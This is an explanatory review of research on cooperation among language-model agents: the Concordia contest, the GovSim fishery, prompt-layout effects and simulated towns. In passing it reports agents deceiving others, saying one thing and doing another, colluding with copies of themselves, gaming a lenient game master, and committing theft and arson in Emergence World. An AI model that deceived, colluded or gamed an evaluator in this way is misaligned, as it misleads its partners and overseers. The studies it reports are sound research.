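The games in the 2024 successor to the Melting Pot contest were written stories, so there was no map to put into words. Agents bargained over fruit, organised strikes or arranged an evening out with friends, and a language model acting as referee decided what happened.

### How Concordia works

The contest ran on Concordia, a software library that Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. They took the idea from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which players describe what their characters try to do and a game master tells them what happens. In Concordia, language models take both roles. A turn has four steps:

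1. An agent writes what it wants to do, for example "Ana asks Ben to join the strike".
2. The game master reads this along with notes on the state of the world, and writes an event statement that settles what happened.
3. The game master updates the grounded variables, which are quantities that the experiment has to track exactly, such as money or votes. It can reject an invalid action, such as paying more than the agent has.
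4. The game master writes an observation for each player who would have noticed the event.

In symbols, the event is a sample from a language model p,

eₜ ~ p(· | f(zₜ), aₜ),

where aₜ is the attempted action, zₜ is the game master's notes and f turns the notes into a prompt. This takes the place of a gridworld's transition function P(s′ | s, a). In a gridworld, ordinary code applies the same rule every time, but in Concordia the outcome can depend on how an agent phrases its action.

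In exchange, agents can do things that a grid doesn't allow, such as making and explaining an offer, or making a promise and later breaking it. The company's several thousand agents will do much the same when they deal with other firms. A story can also disguise a familiar game. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that just asking a language model to play the prisoner's dilemma is not a valid test, because models were trained on many papers about it. Many researchers think the test can be valid if a different story supplies the same incentives.

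### The referee's errors

*RPGBENCH* (2025) tests language models as game engines. It counts the times a model triggers an event whose conditions aren't met and the times it updates the game's variables incorrectly. In a story about a strike, the first mistake might be a boss who gives in when too few workers have walked out, and the second might be a striker who still gets paid.

Game masters can be too strict or too lenient. In one story from *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a player started a spaceship's self-destruct sequence and activated the escape pod. The model acting as game master replied that the sequence had halted and the pod remained dormant, without explaining why. *Large Language Models and Games* (2024), a survey, notes that a model in this role tends to accommodate even bizarre requests. A lenient game master could reward an agent for writing "I convince everyone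 to strike" instead of making an argument, and the agent would then appear persuasive.

These examples come from other games, and the contest's organisers don't report an error rate for their own game master. Random errors would mostly average out over many runs, but a bias towards a certain style of writing would not.

Designers can limit the damage by giving the model less to decide. A Concordia game master can be anything from a free storyteller to a set of hard-coded rules (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, 2025). *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) recommends a ledger in ordinary code that checks whether an action is possible before it changes the world. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), a later Concordia study, agents pick their actions from multiple-choice lists. If every action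 came from a list, the game would lose much of what text adds, so a sensible compromise is to let agents talk freely but have code count the votes and pay the wages.

### The 2024 contest

In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues describe the contest and its results. There were five substrates, and the organisers tagged each one in advance with the abilities they expected it to require:

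| Substrate | The problem | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, convention following, calculation |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different tastes choose a pub, which may turn out to be closed | Persuasion, coordination, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Two to four merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
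| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Persuasion, negotiation |

The labour dispute shows how such a story can contain a social dilemma. If enough workers strike, the boss raises everyone's wages, but a striker loses the day's pay. Suppose there are five workers who earn 10 a day, and a strike by at least three of them wins every worker an extra 20 over the following week. (These numbers are invented.) One worker's payoffs, counting today's wage and any gain from the raise, are then:

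| Other workers on strike | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff for striking** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Payoff for working** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

Everyone does better if all five strike (20 each) than if nobody does (10 each). But an individual worker does better by striking only if exactly two others strike, because with fewer the strike fails even if this worker joins, and with more it succeeds without them. A worker can therefore change the outcome by talking two hesitant colleagues into striking and making a promise to join that they believe, whereas an agent in Cleanup would have to do this without words.

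Entrants submitted only a scaffold, and every scaffold ran on the same model, Gemma 2 9B, so teams could not win by paying for a better one. Each scaffold could call the model only a limited number of times per step. Teams could test their agents on public scenarios for about two months. The organisers then ran the final submissions from 25 teams on 14 held-out scenarios with new settings and unfamiliar partners, using Melting Pot's resident and visitor modes. Finally, the five best entries and a baseline called the rational agent played against each other.

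The contest measured cooperation indirectly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, the page announcing it, includes social welfare in its definition of cooperative intelligence, as the Melting Pot contest did, but says that entries will be ranked by their average returns. The organisers tried to close this gap by designing scenarios in which agents had to cooperate to do well. They acknowledge short-term incentives to defect, but say that defecting typically lowered an agent's own performance. That may be true on average, but in the example above, a worker does best by staying at work while three others strike. A language model assigned the scores based on the outcomes that the game master had written, so a misjudged event could also affect the ranking.

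### Scores and rankings

The average agent scored 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario and 1 is the highest. This does not mean that agents cooperated 42.6% of the time. The average was above 0.5 in several scenarios and close to 0.9 in one. The overall figure is precise, with a standard error of only 0.005, but it is hard to interpret because Smith and colleagues give no score for people or for a stronger model, and a theoretical maximum may be out of reach with uncooperative partners.

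The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a post announcing the winners, reports that 15 submissions did better than the best baseline. In the later statistical analysis, only five were clearly better than the rational agent. Five is the better guide to how many scaffolds helped, since the other ten may have finished ahead by luck.

The order also changed when the best entries met. These are their Elo ratings, a system best known from chess:

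| Agent | Held-out scenarios | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal (winner) | 1564 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 | 1538 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 |

On the usual Elo scale, an agent rated d points above another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. MegaMind's 111-point lead over the rational-agent baseline in the first round corresponds to about 65%, and its 26-point deficit in the final to about 46%. Three other ranking methods put MegaMind fourth in the final, ahead of the baseline, so it may not have been worse than the baseline, though no method put it near the top.

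MegaMind chose from several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while the winner looked for common ground with the other agents and kept track of its own expected profit. The two programs differed in many ways, so comparing them doesn't establish that looking for common ground works better among strong players. It is safer to conclude that the ranking depended on the partners, so a company choosing a scaffold should test it with the kinds of agents it expects the scaffold to encounter.

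The tricks that worked in the Melting Pot contest did badly here. One entry tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, and another, called Sherlock, looked for potential colluders. They ranked 20th and 23rd in the first round, below the baseline in 16th place. This is only weak evidence that collusion doesn't help in text, because Gemma 2 may not have been able to carry out these strategies.

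### Do the tags show that the contest measured cooperation?

Agents scored lower in scenarios tagged for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour or coordination. Each tag reduced the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues argue that this should happen if the benchmark successfully tests those abilities.

This argument has some force because the organisers fixed the tags before the contest, so they couldn't have tagged scenarios as requiring persuasion after seeing that agents did badly in them. The prediction could also have failed, since agents might have scored just as well in scenarios with the tags as in those without them.

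But a scenario can be hard for reasons unrelated to its tags. Haggling is the only substrate without the persuasion tag, so the estimated effect of persuasion depends heavily on how Haggling compares with the other four. Haggling is also a fairly simple game with few players and a numerical price, while the labour dispute lasts several days and involves workers, an organiser and a boss. A small model might do worse in the labour dispute because it loses track of the story. Only Reality Show has the convention-following tag, so anything else that makes Reality Show hard could lower that tag's estimate.

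There are also eight tags but only five substrates. If each test scenario has the same tags as its substrate, the data contain just five combinations of tags, too few to separate eight effects. A statistical model can still produce eight estimates, but they will depend partly on its starting assumptions.

The scoring scale could produce the same pattern. Suppose two scenarios both have a theoretical maximum of 10 points. In the first, the partners are flexible and an ideal agent could earn 9. In the second, they are stubborn and an ideal agent could earn only 5. An agent that earns 6 in the first and 4 in the second gets normalised scores of 0.6 and 0.4. These scores make it look worse with stubborn partners, although it earned 80% of the achievable points with them and only 67% with the flexible ones.

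Smith and colleagues also estimated ability profiles with measurement layouts, the method that Tešić and colleagues applied to Melting Pot. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the baseline. Smith and colleagues included only tags associated with lower scores in these profiles, so the profiles can't independently confirm that those tags make scenarios harder. For most agents, the profiles predicted scores on unseen data better than the agent's average score did. But the model's inputs also included the substrate each score came from, which alone would improve predictions if some substrates are harder than others.

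The tags are therefore modest evidence of construct validity. A better test would change one demand and keep everything else the same, including the payoffs, characters and length. In one version of the labour dispute, two colleagues would already have decided to strike, and in the other they would be undecided but open to argument. If agents did much worse in the second version, a lack of persuasive skill would be a far more likely explanation.

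Researchers would still need to distinguish agents that can't cooperate from those that can but don't. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies situations in which an agent loses nothing by helping others, so self-interest gives it no reason to refuse. A labour dispute in which strikers kept their pay would be a similar check. An agent that still didn't join the strike would probably have misunderstood the situation.

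### Scaffolds, Gemma 2 and current agents

Several entrants reported that their agents scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios, in which case the low scores don't show the best that language models can do. Other changes may also have lowered the scores. Some of the final scenarios included uncooperative partners, and entrants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest.

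The contest provides the most direct evidence about scaffolds, because every team used the same model, Gemma 2. A few scaffolds clearly helped it but might not help a stronger model. Many scaffolds worked by prompting the model to infer what others wanted or to think through the consequences of an action. Current models often do this without being told, so the same scaffold could add nothing or make performance worse.

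The results are much weaker evidence about current LLM agents. Gemma 2 came out in 2024 and was small even then. Smith and colleagues found that agents got distracted, lost track of their goals and acted selfishly, and they often attribute this to the model. Entrants also had trouble with agents that said one thing and did another. Newer models should be much better at following a story and keeping track of a plan, so the score of 0.426 is out of date. They would not necessarily be more cooperative. In Guo and colleagues' Cleanup experiments, GPT-6-Sol could clean but did less of it in later rounds.

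The agents were also playing characters, each given a life history with memories, personality traits and a social position. If a stubborn merchant refuses a fair price, the model may be bad at cooperating, or it may be playing the character as described. The company's agents will represent customers rather than play characters, so their willingness to compromise will depend more on the customers' instructions.

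No one seems to have published a rerun of the contest with a stronger model. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) still used Gemma 2 to simulate three classic psychology experiments in Concordia. Agents with scaffolds based on psychological theories changed their attitudes roughly as people had, while agents without such scaffolds never did. This is further evidence that a scaffold can determine how a small model behaves. But the researchers had to adjust the simulations by hand to get stable results. For example, they first put every character in the same café before the experiment, which caused unintended inner conflict in some of them, so they let each character start somewhere that suited it. If a detail like that can affect the outcome, 14 scenarios are a small sample of the situations agents might face.

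A rerun with a newer model would also need to separate the effect of better agents from that of a better game master and scorer. Smith and colleagues mention no model other than Gemma 2 for running the contest, so it probably filled all three roles. Replacing it everywhere would improve all three at once, and higher scores could come from any of them. Researchers could instead test old and new agents with both the old and the new game master and scorer. If the new agents did better in both setups, the improvement would probably come from the agents themselves.

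## Repeated games with language models: wording, model and group size

Concordia's stories differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why an agent did well in one and badly in another. In a repeated game with fixed rules, researchers can change one detail, such as the layout of a prompt or the number of players, and rerun the game with everything else unchanged. Several studies have done this with language models, and some of their results depended heavily on details that most people would consider unimportant.

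### GovSim: five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a game in which five agents share a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. The simulation reveals what everyone caught.
3. The agents discuss the situation in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.

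If the lake holds h tons and the group catches x, the next month starts with 2(h − x) tons. The group can therefore catch half the fish each month without shrinking the stock. When the lake is full, that is 10 tons per agent. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. A run counts as surviving if the lake lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

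Each model played 15 games, five in each scenario:

| Model | Games that lasted 12 months | Average survival (months) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |

The other eight models in the main results never lasted the year. The top three lasted the year in eight, seven and six of 15 games, and these counts are too close to rank them. The gap between these three and the models that always failed is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

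Many of the failures probably came more from lack of ability than from greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a catch on its own, no model chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer (R² = 0.92). In another experiment, the agents' memory included a warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This increased average survival by four months. Piatti and colleagues present the warning as a prompt for moral reasoning ("what if everybody does that?"), but it also gave the agents a limit they would otherwise have had to calculate, so it isn't clear which part helped.

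Communication mattered too, since the four best models overused the resource by 22% more without the discussion step. But agents first talk after the first harvest, so discussion can't save a group that empties the lake in the first month, as many of the weaker models did. Discussion also had a limited effect on a selfish agent. When a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, although in one game the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

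All of these models are now old, so their survival rates are weak evidence about current models. GovSim is still useful because another team reran it and then changed the scenario given to the agents.

### The same game with household trash

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario with three runs per model. Every retested model passed or failed as in the original study. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo lasted 12 months in all three runs, while GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and the Llama models collapsed within two months. Of the newly tested models, DeepSeek-V3 always survived and GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month.

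Curvo and colleagues then wrote a version in which housemates have to remove trash before it makes their home unlivable. They describe it as mathematically equivalent to the fishery. Eight of the models they tried in this version had failed every fishery run. Five of those eight survived every trash run, and a sixth survived some. If a researcher had used only one version, their conclusion about whether most of these eight models could manage a shared resource would have depended on which one they chose.

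Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models may show something like loss aversion, the human tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. They also note that agents discussed taking turns in the trash version but never in the fishery, perhaps because people often write about sharing chores this way. This second explanation fits the talk of taking turns better than loss aversion does, but telling them apart would require varying the chore and the loss separately.

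The mix of models also affected the outcome. GPT-4o-mini agents typically took 20 tons each in the first month, an equal share of the whole lake. If one agent does this while four others take 10 tons each, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80, so the group has time to talk. Groups of one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents survived every run, after the DeepSeek-V3 agents persuaded the other to cut its catch. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three survived, and with three the lake collapsed in the first month. Good partners did not guarantee survival, since groups of one GPT-4o-mini agent and four GPT-4 Turbo agents never lasted the year.

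### One persona in three layouts

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied little more than the layout of the prompt. They had pairs of identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, with 30 runs per condition. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player that wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in its opponent. The prompt presented this persona as two sentences of prose, a bulleted list or a small table.

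Switching from prose to bullets lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, about 77 in Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a fuller study from the same team, give the change in cooperation for each layout, in percentage points:

| Change of layout | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
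|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with prose and 23.0% with bullets. Bin Tareaf had found that cooperation can range from 0% to 100% between models given the same instructions, and the gap within this one model was 75 percentage points.

Extra emphasis on competition can't fully explain the difference in cooperation between the prose and list personas, at least for GPT-5.2. The personas do differ slightly in content. The prose mentions "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence, while the list makes "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction, which may give it more weight. But the table contains the same instruction as the list, and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as much with the table as with prose.

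Other changes had smaller effects. Describing defection as exploiting the other person raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points compared with the standard labels. Presenting the game history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics, shifted cooperation by at most 6.2 points in GPT-5.2, 2.7 in Claude and 1.0 in DeepSeek. Gemini's largest shift was 13.8 points, but its results varied too much to distinguish this from chance.

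The 19.3-point increase is also a little hard to reconcile with the layout experiment, where the same prose persona produced 98.2% cooperation. Cooperation can't exceed 100%, so GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in at most 80.7% of rounds with the standard labels. Either the two experiments differed in some other part of the prompt or the results vary considerably between batches of runs. In both cases, 98.2% is a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.2 cooperates, even with this persona.

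### Copies can hide a difference or exaggerate it

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, and tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's previous move. Switching the wording from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these programs, compared with 75 points against a copy of itself. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude and Gemini, but for DeepSeek it was smaller, at 1 point compared with 10 against the programs.

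This makes sense if agents respond to each other. When one agent defects a little more often, its partner may retaliate, turning a small difference into a large one. But playing with copies can hide a difference. GPT-5.2's cooperation differed by an average of 59 points between prose and the table when it played the programs, and by only 1 point when it played a copy of itself. A company that tested its agents only with each other would conclude that the two prompts were interchangeable.

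In Ye and colleagues' second testbed, 100 agents with fixed opinions could post, repost and reply on a social network. When the personas were written as prose instead of bullets, GPT-5.2 agents took the same type of action 99.7% of the time across matched runs, but chose the same agent to interact with only 55.1% of the time. With prose personas, GPT-5.2 agents interacted more across opinion groups, while DeepSeek V4 Flash agents did so less.

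The team's two papers differ on which settings matter in this network. In the earlier one, GPT-5.2 agents clustered more by opinion when they saw ten posts instead of five, but making them active more often had no significant effect. In the later one, the number of posts made almost no difference, while how often agents were active had a clear effect. Ye and colleagues propose a checklist for auditing simulations in this way, and their results are a good reason to repeat the audit too.

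### Groups of up to 256

It would be expensive to run hundreds of language models that each make a decision every round. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this by having a model describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a short program. The programs then played the games with no further decisions from the models. They generated 9,216 strategies with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half of the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a selfish one.

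The strategies played three games of 20 rounds each:

- **Public goods:** players decide whether to contribute to a pot, which doubles and is then split equally.
- **Collective risk:** everyone benefits if at least half of the players contribute.
- **Common pool:** players harvest a shared resource with restraint or intensively.

Players couldn't communicate, and they saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

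Willis and colleagues first mixed collective and selfish strategies from the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Changing the group size could reverse the ranking of models. In the common-pool game, Gemini was the most robust model in groups of four, where it did well with any mix of strategies. In groups of 64, Gemini achieved just half of the possible welfare even when all strategies were collective, while Claude and GPT still did well under that condition.

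They then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of someone who was earning more. If user i compares notes with user j, the probability of copying is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ))),

where πᵢ and πⱼ are their payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly payoffs matter. In the main runs β was 1, so p was always between 27% and 73%. Users therefore only leaned towards success, but over 2,000 generations this was enough to change the population. Willis and colleagues ran this part only with groups of 4 and 64:

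| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is 0% at the lowest total a group could earn and 100% at the highest. In all three games, larger groups ended up more selfish and much worse off. This also held when Willis and colleagues changed β or had users play more games per generation.

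Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better partly because some of them contain only collective users, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. If half the population is collective, a random group of four has about a 6% chance (1/2⁴) of being entirely collective. For a group of 64, the chance is effectively zero (1/2⁶⁴).

### Why small groups can mislead

The common-pool game shows what else changes with size. Suppose the stock is S and there are n players, c of whom show restraint. A restrained player takes S/(2n) and an intensive one takes S/n, which leaves

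R = S · c/(2n).

The stock then grows to R + 2R(1 − R/k), where k is the most that the environment can hold. If everyone shows restraint at full stock, R is 0.5k and the stock returns to k. With one defector among four players, R = 3k/8 = 0.375k, and the next round starts with

0.375k + 2 × 0.375k × 0.625 ≈ 0.84k.

With one defector among 256, R = 255k/512 ≈ 0.498k, and the next round starts with about 0.998k.

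In both groups, the defector doubles its harvest for that round. This shrinks everyone's next harvest, including the defector's, by 16% in the group of four but only 0.2% in the group of 256, so a defector in the larger group has almost no reason to stop. The other players there also have very little to react to, especially as most strategies in this game responded to the remaining stock and not to other players' actions. If all 256 players reason like this, the resource is gone after one round.

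A test with four agents can therefore mislead in two directions. It exaggerates the damage that one bad agent does, since that agent would barely affect a large group. It also underestimates how tempting it is for agents to behave badly, because each agent in a small group bears a noticeable part of the harm it causes.

In the public goods game, too, a player's return on their own contribution shrinks as the group grows. A player who contributes 1 point gets back 2/n points, which is 0.5 in a group of four and less than 0.01 in a group of 256. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of group size. If the total benefit of each contribution grew in proportion to the group, the incentive would stay the same, and larger groups might do better than they did here. The results apply best to resources where each user's share of the harm they cause shrinks as the group grows, such as a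 service that slows down when too many agents use it.

There are other reasons not to read the table as a forecast. All three models were small and ran with low reasoning effort. Once a game had begun, their strategies could change only in ways the program already allowed. The prompt also told the models to expect no shared norms. Most importantly, the agents couldn't talk to each other. In GovSim, talking reduced overuse, and every agent could see exactly who had taken too much.

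Wording also mattered in the common-pool game. For all three models, strategies written for the word "collective" were closer to the selfish strategies than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

### Changing the rules

Willis and colleagues conclude that large groups of agents may need institutions that support cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026) examines four candidates: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. The standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs are enough to show how each can change what a self-interested agent should do.

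Repetition makes future cooperation valuable. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that a player who defects once will face defection forever. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) on average, while defecting earns 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating therefore earns at least as much as defecting if δ is 0.5 or more. This result depends on meeting the same partner again.

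Reputation can work when partners change, because a new partner can look up what an agent did before. It requires a reliable record and an identity that the agent can't simply discard. Neither exists in Willis and colleagues' games, where players are anonymous.

**Mediation** lets players hand their decision to a third party. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 3 and refusing earns at most 1. If the other player refuses, delegating earns the same as defecting. A self-interested agent therefore never does worse by delegating than by refusing.

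**Contracts** change the payoffs directly. If both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give that cooperator 3 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. A cooperator facing a defector now gets 3 instead of 0, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does.

Some of these mechanisms work better than others in large groups. In a large public goods game, a player who withholds its contribution to punish one free-rider also hurts everyone else. Fines avoid this problem. With n players, free-riding gains a player 1 − 2/n points, which is always less than 1, so a 1-point fine is enough for four players or 256, as long as someone can identify the free-riders and collect it.

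All of this describes what an agent should do if it follows its payoffs. A model may not follow them if its cooperation falls by 75 points when its persona becomes a bulleted list, so each mechanism also needs testing with the models and prompts that people will use.

### Which conclusions survive

Cooperation rates are the least robust results. They changed with the layout of a persona, the story around a resource and the choice of model, so a figure such as 98.2% describes one prompt in one model. GovSim's passes and failures held up when another team reran the same fishery scenario, but many of the failures disappeared when the scenario was about trash instead of fish. Rankings are also fragile. Gemini ranked lower in groups of 64 than in groups of four.

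The finding that large groups do worse when agents can't communicate is better supported. It held in three games and under several assumptions about imitation, and the payoffs clearly explain it. But it comes from one population of three small models, and nobody has shown that it holds when agents can talk or make binding agreements. Communication in GovSim plausibly helps current models too, but the direct evidence comes from four old ones.

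For the company with several thousand agents, a sensible test would use several versions of the prompt and increase the group size in stages. One defector among 256 barely affects the common pool, but 64 among 256 reduce it to 0.84k, just as one among four does. Keeping the number of selfish agents fixed as the group grows would therefore make large groups look safe, so the company would need to keep their share fixed to learn whether a full-size group can cope with the same proportion of them.

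## Simulated towns: Generative Agents and Emergence World

Researchers have far less control over a simulated town than over a repeated game. The agents have homes and jobs, remember each other and decide for themselves how to spend the day. A town therefore looks much more like a real society of agents than ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma do, but the cause of any particular outcome is harder to identify.

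### How a generative agent works

*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) describes the best-known town, Smallville, which had 25 residents running on GPT-3.5. The model could process only a limited amount of text at once, so the prompt for each action couldn't include an agent's whole history. Much of the scaffold's work was therefore choosing which memories to include.

Each agent has a **memory stream**, a list of dated sentences about what it has seen and done, such as "The refrigerator is empty". When the agent needs to act, the scaffold gives every memory a score:

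score = recency + importance + relevance.

Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory is created, with cleaning a room at 2 and asking someone out on a date at 8. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The scaffold rescales all three to run from 0 to 1, adds them up and puts as many of the top memories as will fit into the prompt. Here is an example with invented numbers for an agent whose neighbour asks about a party:

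| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate breakfast this morning | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Heard about the party yesterday | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Broke up with a partner last week | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Agents that rely on retrieval alone can make shallow choices. When Park and colleagues asked an agent called Klaus to choose someone to spend an hour with, he picked the neighbour he passed most often, whom he barely knew. They added **reflection** to address this. When the importance scores of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model reads the latest 100 memories, writes three questions about them and draws conclusions. These conclusions are stored in the memory stream, so later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

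The last part is **planning**. Without a plan, the model had Klaus eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch was plausible at each of those times. The scaffold therefore has the model outline the day roughly, then split the outline into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. At each time step, the model's output determines whether the agent continues with the plan or reacts to something it has noticed.

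### The Valentine's Day party

Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café, and gave another, Maria, a crush on Klaus. They scripted nothing else about the event. Isabella invited people she met, Maria helped her decorate and asked Klaus to come, and the news spread by word of mouth. After two days of game time, 12 other agents had heard about the party, and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they were busy, and four said they were interested but hadn't planned to go. Seven agents also heard that another agent was running for mayor.

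Park and colleagues confirmed that every agent who claimed to know about the party had a conversation in its memory where it learned of it. This is good evidence that language models with this scaffold can pass on news and turn up at the same place at the right time. It is very weak evidence of how far such news usually spreads, because the figures come from one two-day simulation. The model's politeness may also explain some of the success, since the agents were so agreeable that Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, including a Shakespeare reading that didn't match her interests.

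### What the raters judged

To test the scaffold, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of the two days, with questions such as "Who is running for mayor?" They compared answers from the full scaffold with answers from versions that lacked some types of memory, and with answers that crowdworkers wrote in character. One hundred people each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked the five sets of answers by how believable they were:

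| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memories, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

The ratings use TrueSkill, a system for ranking video game players. If Park and colleagues kept its default settings, the full scaffold would beat the version without reflection in about 69% of comparisons and the version without memory in about 93%. They describe the second gap as eight standard deviations, which makes it sound larger than it is, because those standard deviations measure uncertainty in the ratings and shrink as more people vote.

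All versions of the agents answered interview questions from the same history, which the full scaffold had produced. Park and colleagues didn't rerun the town without reflection because the runs would have diverged and been hard to compare. The experiment therefore shows that reflection makes interview answers more believable, but not that the agents needed it to organize the party.

Believability is also different from predictive accuracy. Smallville's residents don't correspond to real people, so there was no behaviour to predict, and a believable answer can be wrong. One agent said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the economist. Believability is the right measure for video game characters, one of the uses Park and colleagues had in mind, but a poor one for predicting how a real town would respond to a new policy or how a company's agents will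 behave next month.

### Emergence World

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built the towns in *Emergence World* to study LLM agents themselves. Each town has ten agents, more than 40 places and over 120 tools, many of which work only in certain places. The agents keep diaries, publish blogs and can change the town's constitution by a 70% vote. Their energy runs down constantly, and recharging it costs credits. They start with three credits and can earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. An agent dies if its energy reaches zero or if the others vote to remove it.

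Five towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four ran on a single model each and the fifth on a mixture of all four. The runs lasted up to 15 days:

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Rule-breaking share of actions | New constitutional articles | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0 | 4 |
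| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 15 | 12 |

The rule-breaking figures mostly cover punches, thefts and arson. The deception column leaves out 11 false statements that Claude agents made in experiments they had announced.

The labels that Akkil and colleagues give the towns don't always fit their own criteria. They call the Grok town a "collapse", which they define as losing more than half of the agents before the end. The GPT-5-mini and mixed towns also meet that definition, but Akkil and colleagues label the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance", a category meant for towns whose population is intact.

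The GPT-5-mini agents never voted, so they can't have removed each other and must have run out of energy. The competence confound applies here too, so we can learn little from this outcome about how these agents would treat each other if they could keep themselves alive.

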